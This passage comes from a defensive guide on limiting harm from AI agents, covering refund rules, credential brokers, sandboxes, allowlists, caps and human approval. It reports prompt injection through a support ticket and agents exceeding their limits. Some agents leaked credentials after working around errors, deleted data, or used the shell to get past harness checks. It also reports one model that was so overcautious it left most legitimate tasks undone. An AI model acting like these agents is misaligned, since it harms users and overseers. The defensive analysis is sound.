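The first request is for the broken mug. The second comes from a different ticket, 4131, in which a customer complains about a chipped plate and adds a line telling "support staff" to also refund an old order for a kettle. Suppose the agent follows that instruction.

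| | Condition | Mug, ticket 4127 | Kettle, ticket 4131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The support agent, with a current delegation from Ana | Met | Met |
| Action | Refund to the original means of payment | Met | Met |
| Resource | The order attached to the ticket, belonging to the customer who opened it and not yet refunded | Met | Not met: the plate's order is attached |
| Environment | A production token at the production refund service | Met | Met |
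| Amount | No more than 50 dollars, and no more than the customer paid | Met: 18 dollars | Met: 35 dollars |
| Decision | | Allow | Refuse |

The kettle request has a valid identity and a modest amount, and the customer did buy the kettle, so checks on those facts alone would have allowed the refund. The resource condition blocks it, even if nobody detects the prompt injection. The agent can pass the refusal on to a colleague of Ana's, but it can't overrule the service.

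In the test environment, the rule has the same five conditions, except that it requires a test token at the test refund service. The shop can therefore test the rule itself. If a test agent sends its token to the production service, the request fails the environment condition.

The rule can't verify that the mug is broken, so a customer who lies about it gets 18 dollars, as might happen with a human employee. A reader who commented on NIST's post made the more general point that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does within that reach. That is a fair criticism of treating permissions as a complete answer. Permissions do let the shop choose the largest mistake it will accept on one ticket.

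### AgentGuard

Few teams would want to write such checks separately for every agent. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a general tool for these checks, built mainly at Fudan University. The tool uses attribute-based access control, which bases decisions on properties of the request and not just on a fixed list of who may do what.

AgentGuard places a small client between the agent and its tools. Adding the client takes about ten lines of code. Before a tool runs, the client sends a description of the call to a separate control server and waits for the server to allow the call, deny it or send it for review. The server can base its decision on the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool and its inputs, the address the call would contact, and the agent's earlier actions in the session.

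The history matters because calls that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Reading a customer's record is part of the support agent's job, and sending email might be too, but an email to a stranger right after reading the record could be a leak. A rule that is applied to each call separately would miss this.

The server can inspect a call using fixed rules, a language model, or a person. Administrators write the rules in a small policy language or by filling in forms, and can see in the same interface why the server allowed or refused a call. Only the fixed rules are predictable enough for payments. The model could still usefully flag suspicious calls, provided it can't approve something the rules forbid.

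Luo and colleagues compare AgentGuard's features with those of ten other systems and find that it covers more kinds of risk and works with more kinds of agent. They report no experiment and give no figures for how many attacks it stops, how many legitimate calls it blocks or how much it slows an agent down.

AgentGuard's server relies on an identity and role supplied by the agent's side, so a team would want to confirm them with something like a SPIFFE certificate. The client enforces the server's decision, so a tool call that bypasses the client also bypasses the check. A command line with access to the payment key would make this possible. AgentGuard is therefore best seen as an addition to narrow credentials. Luo and colleagues leave the protection of several agents working together to future versions.

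### NIST's ten tenets

NIST set out ten principles for managing agents' identities on 27 October 2026, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three co-authors. The paper draws on more than 600 responses to the February concept paper. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles cover companies' and consumers' agents, and together require the following.

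- Each agent has an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try.
- A record of its actions shows any tampering, and the agent cannot alter it.

NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that the tenets have to work together. Against a confused deputy, for example, it recommends delegation, least privilege, a policy separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same facts. The shop's refund rule needs all four. Nobody would be answerable for the refund without Ana's delegation, and the kettle refund would go through without the limit to one order. If the model applied the rule itself, a persuasive ticket might lead it to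 approve a refund that the rule forbids.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. Its August post describes some of the difficulties. OAuth and SPIFFE are established, but standards for passing authority along a chain of agents are still emerging. Consumers' agents pose a harder problem. If a customer gives her shopping agent her password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer, and work on credentials to tie such an agent to its user is at an early stage.

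The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members develop identity standards, sees a similar gap between the fine-grained control people expect and what organisations have installed. Ryan Galluzzo, a co-author of the tenets, told a conference that standards are normally much more mature when his centre begins this kind of project (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). Most respondents to NIST would rather extend the existing standards than replace them.

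NIST plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples. A company deploying agents before that guide appears can still largely follow the tenets, because separate identities, short-lived tokens and checks outside the model all work with existing technology, at least for agents that stay within one company.

### What if nobody knows the task in advance?

The refund rule was easy to write because the support agent does the same few tasks repeatedly. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. A coding agent may need to read one file or two hundred, and often it can't tell which until it has read the first. If its permissions are too narrow, it fails at legitimate work. People then tend to widen them until the failures stop, and end up with something like Crane's token.

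One option is to set permissions when the task arrives. In the GitLab example of Christodorescu and colleagues, a system would read the user's first request and grant access only to the one comment box. But by the next request, the agent's context contains text from the issue, which an attacker may have written, and a model that works out new permissions from that context could be misled into granting too much. Clearing the context first is secure but erases the agent's record of its work. Christodorescu and colleagues hope for policy languages precise enough for software to calculate how a new permission changes the agent's total access, but they present this as a research problem.

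CaMeL and FIDES, two research designs, make the agent commit to its actions earlier by first writing a program that would carry out the user's task. Other software can then analyse that program for actions or data flows that don't fit the request. This gives security reviewers something like the fixed program they are used to. The approach depends on tools with clear meanings, such as "issue refund", and would help much less with a tool that runs any command.

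NIST warns that people who are asked to approve too many permissions start to click "allow" without reading the requests. Human approval therefore works better for a few serious actions than as a substitute for deciding which permissions the agent needs.

The objection is correct that exact least privilege is often impossible for open-ended work, but a team can still rule out the worst actions without predicting every useful one. The shop may not know which files its coding agent will need next week, but it knows that the agent will never need to delete the live order database. It can set a fixed outer limit that excludes such actions and grant narrower permissions within that limit as tasks arise. The Five Eyes agencies similarly suggest giving an agent little access at first and extending it only as evidence accumulates that the agent uses it well.

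Separate environments make this easier. In a development environment that holds only made-up orders, the coding agent can have wide permissions because there is little to damage. Its identity should have no rights in production, where a separate identity should deploy approved changes. This works only if the agent has no way to reach production from development. NIST notes that even a tightly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the US government's incident practices of October 2026 tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". If a production key is left in the development environment, the coding agent can use it despite the limits on its own identity.

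## How can an agent use secrets without seeing them?

The shop's agent can refund the broken mug without knowing the payment key. Separate software, called a broker, can hold the key and attach it to an approved request after it leaves the agent, so that the payment provider accepts the request. A prompt injection then can't make the agent reveal the key, because the agent never had it. Many organisations still leave secrets where their agents can read them, often without noticing.

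### How secrets reach a model and leak from it

Programs usually get their secrets from configuration files or from environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers often keep these values in a plain text file called .env. An agent with command-line access can usually read both the files and the variables.

*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a leak reported in November 2026. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. According to the assistant's own account, it exposed production passwords and HR tokens after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. As at PocketOS, the agent looked for a way around an ordinary error. A code review doesn't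 require production passwords, so the safest remedy would have been to keep them off that computer.

Command output can also carry secrets, because the harness adds it to the context. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 "skills", packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. The researchers searched the skills for signs of leaks, then ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials and tracked where the credentials went. They found problems in 520 skills, 83 of them deliberately malicious. In the other 437, printed output accounted for 1,007 of 1,371 flaws. Programmers often print a token to check that their code works, then forget to remove the line. This does little harm on a programmer's own screen, but when an agent runs the code, the token enters the model's context, and an attacker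 can then try to get the agent to repeat it.

Error messages can also expose secrets. SRLabs, a security research firm, found an online AI agent whose web server had a debugging option switched on. Anybody could trigger an error page that listed the server's environment variables, including an administrator's credentials. The system behind it held millions of employee accounts.

Many tools mask secrets in logs, as GitLab does for automated tests, but the same values can leak elsewhere. Luke Marshall of Truffle Security describes a test in the public ocserv project that wrote its environment variables to a file. The project then published the file, which contained an access token in plain text.

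Agents also save secrets in their own files. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. When a user chose "Yes, and don't ask again", it could save the exact command, including any password, in a settings file. The security firm Apiiro found 104,185 of these files on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. About one in a hundred held a real secret. Including older versions, shared settings and saved conversations, Apiiro counted 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories (projects stored with their history). It did not test whether the secrets still worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key did.

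Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the program tells git to ignore the file when creating it, so people must have added the exposed copies by hand. This explanation is incomplete. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the instruction to git stays on the developer's computer and isn't copied with the project. Claude was listed as co-author of the change to the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, so it may well have added many of the files itself, perhaps when a user asked it to save all current changes.

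Secrets are harder to find in stored conversations than in code. *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* (Dodds, 2026) points out that engineers paste keys into chats and that the agent's vendor may store the transcript. A scanner that searches a company's code will not find keys in that transcript.

### Four places to keep a secret

The table compares four designs, from least to most protected.

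| Design | When the model can see the secret | What an attacker who controls the agent can get |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the prompt | Always | The secret |
| Secret in the agent's environment | When a command or error prints it | The secret |
| Secret fetched from a vault at run time | When the agent's code prints it after fetching it | Any secret the agent may fetch, usable until it expires or someone replaces it |
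| Secret held by a broker | Only if a service includes it in a reply | The actions that the broker allows |

Putting a secret in the prompt is the easiest design but the least secure. Radware's *The New .env* reports hundreds of public projects with a live password or key in the instruction file that coding agents read. Adding "never reveal this key" gives little protection, because the model reads an attacker's text alongside that instruction.

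A secret in an environment variable or file stays out of the agent's context until something prints it, which is how the November leak happened. Malware can also read the variable or file. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, analysed the Shai-Hulud attacks and found malware that searches for more than 80 environment variables and 130 file paths. The harness, its credentials and the agent's code often share one container. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service that runs the harness outside the sandbox, so there are no credentials where the agent's code runs.

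A vault is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form, checks who is asking for one and records each request. It removes the need for permanent copies in files and lets a team replace a secret in one place. But the program that fetches the secret then holds it, and so may any other code running alongside. GitHub's build service similarly stores secrets and passes them to automated jobs when they run, so safe storage does not protect a secret from malware in the job that receives it. In November 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to add malware to tens of thousands of GitHub repositories. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that in more than 1,800 of them the malware ran and sent build secrets and cloud credentials to the attacker.

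A broker never gives the secret to the agent's side. Anthropic recommends this design for deployments that need extra protection. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one version for agents in healthcare, where an audit had found credentials scattered across start-up scripts, settings files and .env files. In this version, a small proxy runs beside each agent. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a key, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. The proxy also limits how often the agent can call, how much it can send and which addresses it can reach.

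### The refund through a broker

The refund service that the shop placed in front of its payment provider can act as a broker. It runs on its own server, where the agent can only send it requests.

1. The model returns a tool call to refund 18 dollars for ticket 4127. Its context contains the refund tool's description and inputs, but no key.
2. The harness sends the request to the refund service with the agent's short-lived token.
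3. The service checks the token and the five conditions of the refund rule. The request for the kettle would fail here, before the service had fetched the key.
4. The service writes a new request to the payment provider. It takes the provider's address from its own settings, so the model can't send the request anywhere else.
5. It fetches the live payment key from the vault, attaches it and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
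6. The provider refunds the 18 dollars.
7. The service returns the result and a reference number to the harness. Its log records the ticket, the amount and the decision, but not the key.

The shop could add a person's approval between steps 3 and 4. Onyx sells a broker of this kind, which pauses risky actions for approval before it attaches the credential. The agents hold placeholders, and the broker swaps in the real secrets only for approved destinations. With such a broker, a team doesn't have to write a separate service for every tool.

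The harness still holds a secret of its own, the private key that proves its identity to the refund service. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping such keys in hardware so that an attacker can't copy them, as passkeys do for people.

The fixed address in step 4 matters because models often send secrets to unsafe addresses. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models login details for fictional services and asked them to sign in at web addresses, half of them unsafe. The models submitted account details in 19.9% to 76.7% of the unsafe cases. Some of these cases involved the correct address without encryption rather than an impostor, and they caused the most leaks for nearly every model. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked details in 90.6% of the unencrypted cases but only 9.4% of those with a misspelled address.

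When the models only had to sort an inbox, Claude Opus 4.8 was cautious enough to leak details in only 1.8% of unsafe cases, but it left 88.3% of the legitimate tasks undone. Giving the models the official addresses and telling them to compare addresses reduced leaks and increased completed tasks for five of the seven. Ahmed and colleagues did not test a broker, which could make the same comparison in ordinary code and refuse every unencrypted connection.

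### What a broker does not stop

A broker keeps the payment key from an attacker, but it still issues any refund its rules allow, including one for a customer who lies about the mug. An attacker who controls the agent can likewise use it to request any action the broker permits.

The PocketOS deletion shows why those rules matter. If Crane had put his Railway token behind a broker that forwarded every request to Railway, the agent would never have seen the token but could still have deleted the volume. A broker that forwarded only requests about domains would have blocked the deletion, providing a limit that Railway's own tokens lacked.

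*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests a broker that checks such limits outside the model. The broker, about 160 lines of Python, blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded against a default set-up: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra privileges and a compromised sub-agent. This shows that the checks can be simple, but the test was small and run by the broker's designers. A hijacked agent could also still do whatever its token allowed.

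An agent can also leak data without seeing any secret. Pluto Security examined Anthropic's service for running agents and confirmed that credentials in its vault never enter the sandbox. But by default the sandbox could contact any address on the internet, so an agent that had legitimately read customers' details could have sent them to an outsider.

The broker becomes a valuable target because it holds many secrets and handles the requests that use them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the same problem in services that forward agents' queries to model providers. Such a service has access to every prompt and reply in plain text, and the agent can't tell whether the service has altered a reply. A team that adopts a broker has to protect it at least as well as the most powerful credential inside it.

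### A test of one vault

In September 2026, Corvic AI published *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026), a test of its own broker, Corvic Security Vault. All five authors work for the company. The paper describes a leak as a chain of five stages.

1. Someone puts a reusable secret in a prompt, a file or a tool's settings.
2. Conversation history, logs, memory and generated code copy it.
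3. A prompt injection, a malicious tool or a simple mistake triggers its disclosure or misuse.
4. The secret authorises a harmful action.
5. The secret keeps working outside the original session.

A broker can prevent the first two stages by keeping the secret from the agent. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that a broker alone doesn't prevent the last two, because an agent without the secret can still request a destructive action its connection permits.

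They ran two experiments on 27 September inside the product's sandbox. Each gave the sandbox a single connection, one to FRED, a US economic data service, and the other to GitHub. Code in the sandbox then searched for the credential in environment variables, in files and in its own outgoing requests. It also contacted "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive, to check whether the vault attached the credential to requests for the wrong destination. Finally, it tried two addresses from which programs on cloud servers can often obtain credentials.

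All 16 security checks gave the expected result. The GitHub request succeeded although the code that made it held no credential. The code found no secret in 20 environment variables, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. The echo services received no credential, and the two cloud addresses did not respond.

The connection to FRED failed because FRED requires its key in the URL, but the vault was set up to send it in a header. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a configuration fault, which is reasonable because no secret leaked. But the failure weakens the FRED experiment, because the echo services would also have received no key if the vault had attached none to any request. The GitHub experiment is stronger evidence because it shows the vault attaching a working credential to the right request and withholding it from others.

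Neither experiment exposed a model to an attack. Kenney and colleagues ran a fixed list of checks and did not test redirects, in which an approved site passes a request on to another address. They also used their own judgement to rate eight threats with and without the vault. With the vault, the rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 points to 4, for prompt injection from 25 to 12, and for a connection with too many privileges only from 20 to 15. The study shows only that the product kept a credential out of the places they checked, on one day and with one working connection.

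### How people handle secrets in practice

*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports a survey that 1Password ran between 26 May and 3 June 2026. The 1,000 respondents were full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half in development or engineering. 60% said they used a dedicated vault or secrets manager, but 30% said they kept secrets in an environment file, 25% wrote them directly into code or settings, and 23% shared them through Slack, email or similar tools. Respondents could choose several answers, and 64% combined secure and insecure methods.

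Buying a vault doesn't mean that people stop storing secrets elsewhere. Forty percent of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended, and 47% said one of their agents had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content.

1Password sells credential management and, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, is building a credential broker, so it benefits from alarming results. The survey's answers came from an online panel, and nobody checked them against the companies' systems. Some figures also cover more than agents. For example, 27% reported a security incident involving an overprivileged "non-human identity", a term that includes ordinary service accounts. The survey is better evidence that insecure habits are common than it is of how often agents cause breaches.

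### Separate secrets for each environment

The shop's test and production environments need different secrets, stored under different paths in the vault. The test refund service can read "testing/payment-key", and the production service can read "production/payment-key". Each service authenticates with its workload identity, and the vault refuses requests for the other service's path. The code is the same in both environments and contains neither key, so promoting a new version doesn't copy a secret. Development needs no payment key because its refund tool is a stand-in.

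No production secret should be on a developer's machine. In TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*, GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, lists exposed production keys among the weaknesses companies need to find on developers' machines. A developer investigating a live problem can sign in under their own name for a short time, preferably through a broker. Copying the key to their laptop would be quicker, but every agent on it might then be able to read the key.

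Rotation means replacing a secret regularly, or as soon as it may have leaked. For a routine change, the shop creates a second payment key, puts it in the vault, checks that refunds work with it and then revokes the old one. Revoking the old key first would stop refunds until the new one is in place, but that may be the right choice after a leak, because a thief could be using the key. Rotation can also break programs that nobody knew were using the secret. In the 1Password survey, 38% reported disruptions from problems such as expired or revoked credentials. One network administrator described a major outage that began with an agent using an expired credential. The shop can rehearse the change in the testing environment, where a failure does no harm.

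Scanning finds some misplaced secrets. Scanners mostly look for recognisable formats, such as the prefix that a provider puts on its keys, so they can miss an ordinary database password typed into a command. Of the 1,122 Claude Code settings files with real secrets, the scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643, and both missed 215. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reports that 55% of the hardcoded secrets in about 82,000 configuration files for coding agents had no format that a scanner could match to a provider.

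Some scanners now run during an agent's session. GitGuardian's tool checks prompts and tool calls before they go ahead and can block them. It also checks output, but can only warn about secrets it finds there, according to Help Net Security's *Product showcase*. A command that prints every environment variable may contain no secret itself, so the tool might detect the leak only after it has happened.

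Deleting a leaked secret from a file doesn't stop it from working. Git keeps earlier versions, and other people may have copies. Chen and colleagues found that secrets removed from 107 repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies. Marshall scanned 5.6 million public GitLab repositories and found 17,430 credentials that still worked (Techzine, *Large-scale GitLab scan reveals more than 17,000 leaked secrets*). The reliable remedy is to revoke the secret at the service that issued it, which disables every copy at once.

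Test credentials need the same treatment, since they can end up in production. Suppose the shop's developers create a help-desk account called "test-agent" with a simple password, and someone later copies the help desk's settings to production. The account now opens real tickets, but the developers still consider its password harmless. In the 1Password survey, 34% said their company had failed to rotate credentials or left them active too long, though the question was not specific to test credentials. The shop can give each test credential an expiry date and try them all against production before every release. If any work, the shop should revoke them before going ahead with the release.

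## What limits the harm when an agent takes a wrong action?

An agent with narrow permissions can still misuse the access it has, even if it can't see the secrets it uses. Controls that work regardless of the model's output limit the damage, such as isolation, spending caps, delays, separate backups and a way to stop the agent. Each covers only some kinds of mistake, so a team needs several.

### An instruction is not a limit

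A database login without permission to delete limits the harm an agent can do, because the database rejects any delete command sent through that login. The instruction "Never delete anything" works only when the model follows it. Training does not make the instruction an enforced limit because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a trained model still complies only with some probability, which depends on the input. An attacker can often choose that input, so only the enforced limit is a security boundary.

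*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In 56 of them, the model had not followed the user's explicit instructions. Sometimes it ignored a rule. In 28 reports, the rule was no longer in the context because the harness had shortened a long session. A better model might stop ignoring rules, but no model can follow a rule that is missing from its context. The reports come from people who had something to complain about, so they can illustrate how instructions fail but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

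A limit on an agent's actions has to apply where the effect happens, in the file system, the database or the payment service. Some checks in a harness are easy to get around. Many harnesses search shell commands for dangerous text, such as "rm", the usual command for deleting a file, but an agent can delete the same file with a line of Python. In 77 reports, an agent could use the shell to get past rules that applied only to the harness's built-in tools.

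Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of wrong actions an agent attempts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend combining explicit "do-not-do" rules with hard constraints that the agent cannot override.

### Isolating the code that an agent runs

Isolation limits the damage from harmful commands, whether the agent made a mistake or installed a malicious package. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in that kernel can let code escape to the host. A small virtual machine runs its own kernel, so code that takes over this kernel must still break through the software that runs the virtual machine, which usually exposes far less to attack. The virtual machine uses some extra memory and starts more slowly than a container.

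A container may be enough for an agent that runs its own team's tests. A virtual machine is the better choice for running code from strangers or for an agent that constantly reads hostile text. Neither protects anything the team puts inside it. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that deleted project files within a sandbox and leaked credentials the user had shared with the sandbox.

Sandboxes also block legitimate work. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the job, for example because it blocked test suites or access to graphics processors. Harnesses often respond by offering to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and people who see this offer often enough turn the sandbox off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. However, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human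 Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that letting commands run unprompted inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%.

To reduce the risk of unintended changes, the agent starts with read-only access, and the team adds write access one tool at a time. The team should enforce this limit through the database account's permissions, not by checking how queries are worded. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that a query beginning with SELECT, the command for reading, can call a function that changes data. Read-only access does not prevent leaks, because leaking data requires only read access.

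### Controlling where data can go

Egress control limits data leaks. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, and all its traffic passes through a proxy that checks each destination against an allowlist of approved addresses. The shop's support agent needs only the help desk, the order database, the refund service and the model provider, so the proxy blocks every other destination.

Even if an allowlist limits which addresses an agent can reach, data can leave through an approved one. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. An allowlist probably would not have blocked it, because most developers need to download from that kind of site.

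Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that, like AgentGuard, considers the agent's earlier actions. Once a session has read data, any call that could send data out needs approval, unless every destination is on the allowlist. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 successful attacks, they could identify the action that did the damage. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29, while a simpler rule that asks before every write would have caught 18. The guard caught the other 11 because it treats web page requests, whose addresses can carry data, as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. These were replays, so it is unknown whether a person would have approved the actions.

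An allowlist goes out of date when a service moves to a new address, which makes the agent's work fail, or when an entry stays on the list after it is no longer needed. The second problem is more dangerous because nobody notices it. An attacker could buy an abandoned domain that the proxy still trusts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that outdated lists can give agents more access than anyone intended. The shop can give every entry an owner and an expiry date, and use the log of refused connections to find missing addresses.

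### Caps on money and pace

The shop's 50-dollar limit applies to a single refund, and an agent can issue many. A spending limit caps the total refunded, at perhaps 500 dollars a day, and a rate limit caps the number of refunds, at perhaps 20 an hour. The count has to cover all of the agent's sessions and be stored outside the agent, or a restart will reset it to zero. Rate limits also interrupt an agent stuck in a loop, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend them for disrupting malicious tasks.

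A cap will sometimes block legitimate refunds, for example after a courier breaks a vanload of mugs. The shop could set the cap a little above the refunds it makes on its busiest normal day and send anything over it to Ana, the head of support.

### Dry runs, staged changes and undo

A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. It helps when the agent or its user misunderstands a command, as Grigorev did with Terraform. The preview must come from the system that would make the change, because the agent's own description may repeat the misunderstanding.

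With staging, the agent works on a provisional copy and somebody else makes the changes final. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command so that the agent can see which files were affected and undo the changes. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the damage seemed to fit the goal, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, at 99%, and needed less attention from the user. Because a snapshot cannot undo a leak, YoloFS prompts the user before the agent reads a sensitive file.

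A service can get a similar benefit by delaying deletion, as Railway now does. Where neither is practical, the tool can prepare to undo its own change. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools with three parts, where the first saves whatever an undo would need, the second makes the change, and the third reverses it. For instance, before a tool deletes a database, the first part copies the database's structure and rows. Tools that make payments or send external emails have no third part, so the system marks them as unrecoverable and holds their calls until the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

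"Reversible" can promise more than it delivers. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration has three requirements.

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. Whoever is acting can put that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

A log may meet the first requirement and fail the other two. Restoring a copy can also destroy later work. In one test, removing a table that an agent had created left the database looking as it had at the start, but also erased a row added since. A refund fails the second requirement because the shop can't reverse it unless the customer sends the money back.

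Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can undo, and publish draft labels for 536 tools. One of them reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with only 75. When the reviewer disagreed, it was usually because the draft made an action look easier to undo than it was. A team should therefore use such labels as a starting point and test whether it can undo its own tools' actions.

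Few agent systems can undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. Ways to reverse an outside effect, such as a payment, were even rarer.

Backups are the last resort for data. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell the outcome, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent. Crane and Grigorev both lost their backups along with their databases. Backups should be kept in a separate account, and no credential on the agent's machine should be able to delete them. The shop should also restore one from time to time to check whether it works and how many hours of orders would be missing.

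### What people approve

Asking a person before an irreversible action may be a weak safeguard, because in practice people approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests, though that figure alone proves little because most requests are harmless.

The same article describes a more telling experiment, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual, and Anthropic published the result while making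 the automated check its default. Neither point easily explains why testers refused less often after seeing more requests.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 36% for access to the internet and connected tools, and 21% for reading secrets. People who reviewed the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful about its actions. Those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were less careful, with 70% often approving something without close review, against 43% of the rest. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. Warning people about the risk is therefore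 unlikely to be enough.

Users who tire of approval requests also write rules that stop them permanently. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything.

Better permission requests would help people catch wrong actions. "Run python3 setup.py?" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

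These findings support reserving approval for a few serious actions and making each request specific. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Their examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. The shop's agent sends traffic to approved addresses too often to require approval each time, so the allowlist is a better control for that traffic.

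An automated reviewer can take over many of the smaller decisions. Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so that the agent's arguments and text from a hostile web page can't sway it. In an early test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped what the user had authorised, usually because it recognised the danger but concluded that the user had agreed. This makes it much more reliable than a tired person, but much less reliable than a fixed limit, such as a payment service that cannot pay more than 500 dollars a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

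### Logs and a way to stop

Logs don't prevent wrong actions, but a team needs them to tell what to repair. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in environments where they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. The harness can send each record to a separate system that allows new entries but not changes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also calls for tamper-evident records at every stage of an agent's work.

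Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people gave up on reviewing logs because of time pressure, fatigue and too much information. The shop could send Ana an alert for a few events, such as a refused refund or a connection to an unknown address, and keep the rest of the log for investigations.

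Ending its process does not fully stop the agent, because its tokens may still work and other agents may still be carrying out tasks it gave them. The shop could use the following procedure.

1. Block the agent's identity at the refund service, which takes effect on the next call.
2. Withdraw Ana's delegation and the agent's certificate, so that it gets no new tokens.
3. Stop the harness and any agents it has started.
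4. Cancel refunds that are still waiting.
5. Save the log and the agent's context for the investigation.
6. Replace every secret that the agent could have read.

The order of the steps matters because a process that restarts automatically could resume paying refunds if step 3 came first. The shop should rehearse the steps on its test system and measure how long refunds continue after someone orders the stop. Some stops can be automatic. For example, Claude Code's automated reviewer hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is there.

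The agencies also advise keeping earlier versions of an agent so a team can return to one that behaved well. They recommend extending the agent's autonomy gradually and reducing it after failures. For example, the agent might need Ana's approval for every refund in the first month and only for unusual ones after that.

### How Agentao builds in the checks

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that developers can embed in their own applications. The model proposes a tool call, and ordinary code then allows it, refuses it or asks a person. The code goes through a series of steps until one produces a decision.

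1. Refuse anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions.
2. In read-only mode, refuse any tool that can make changes.
3. Refuse whatever the rules for this particular run forbid.
4. Apply the rules of the application in which the agent is embedded.
5. Apply the rules of the current mode. Besides read-only, there are modes for planning, for changes within one project and for broad access.
6. If nothing has matched, ask a person when the tool's settings call for confirmation. Otherwise allow the call.

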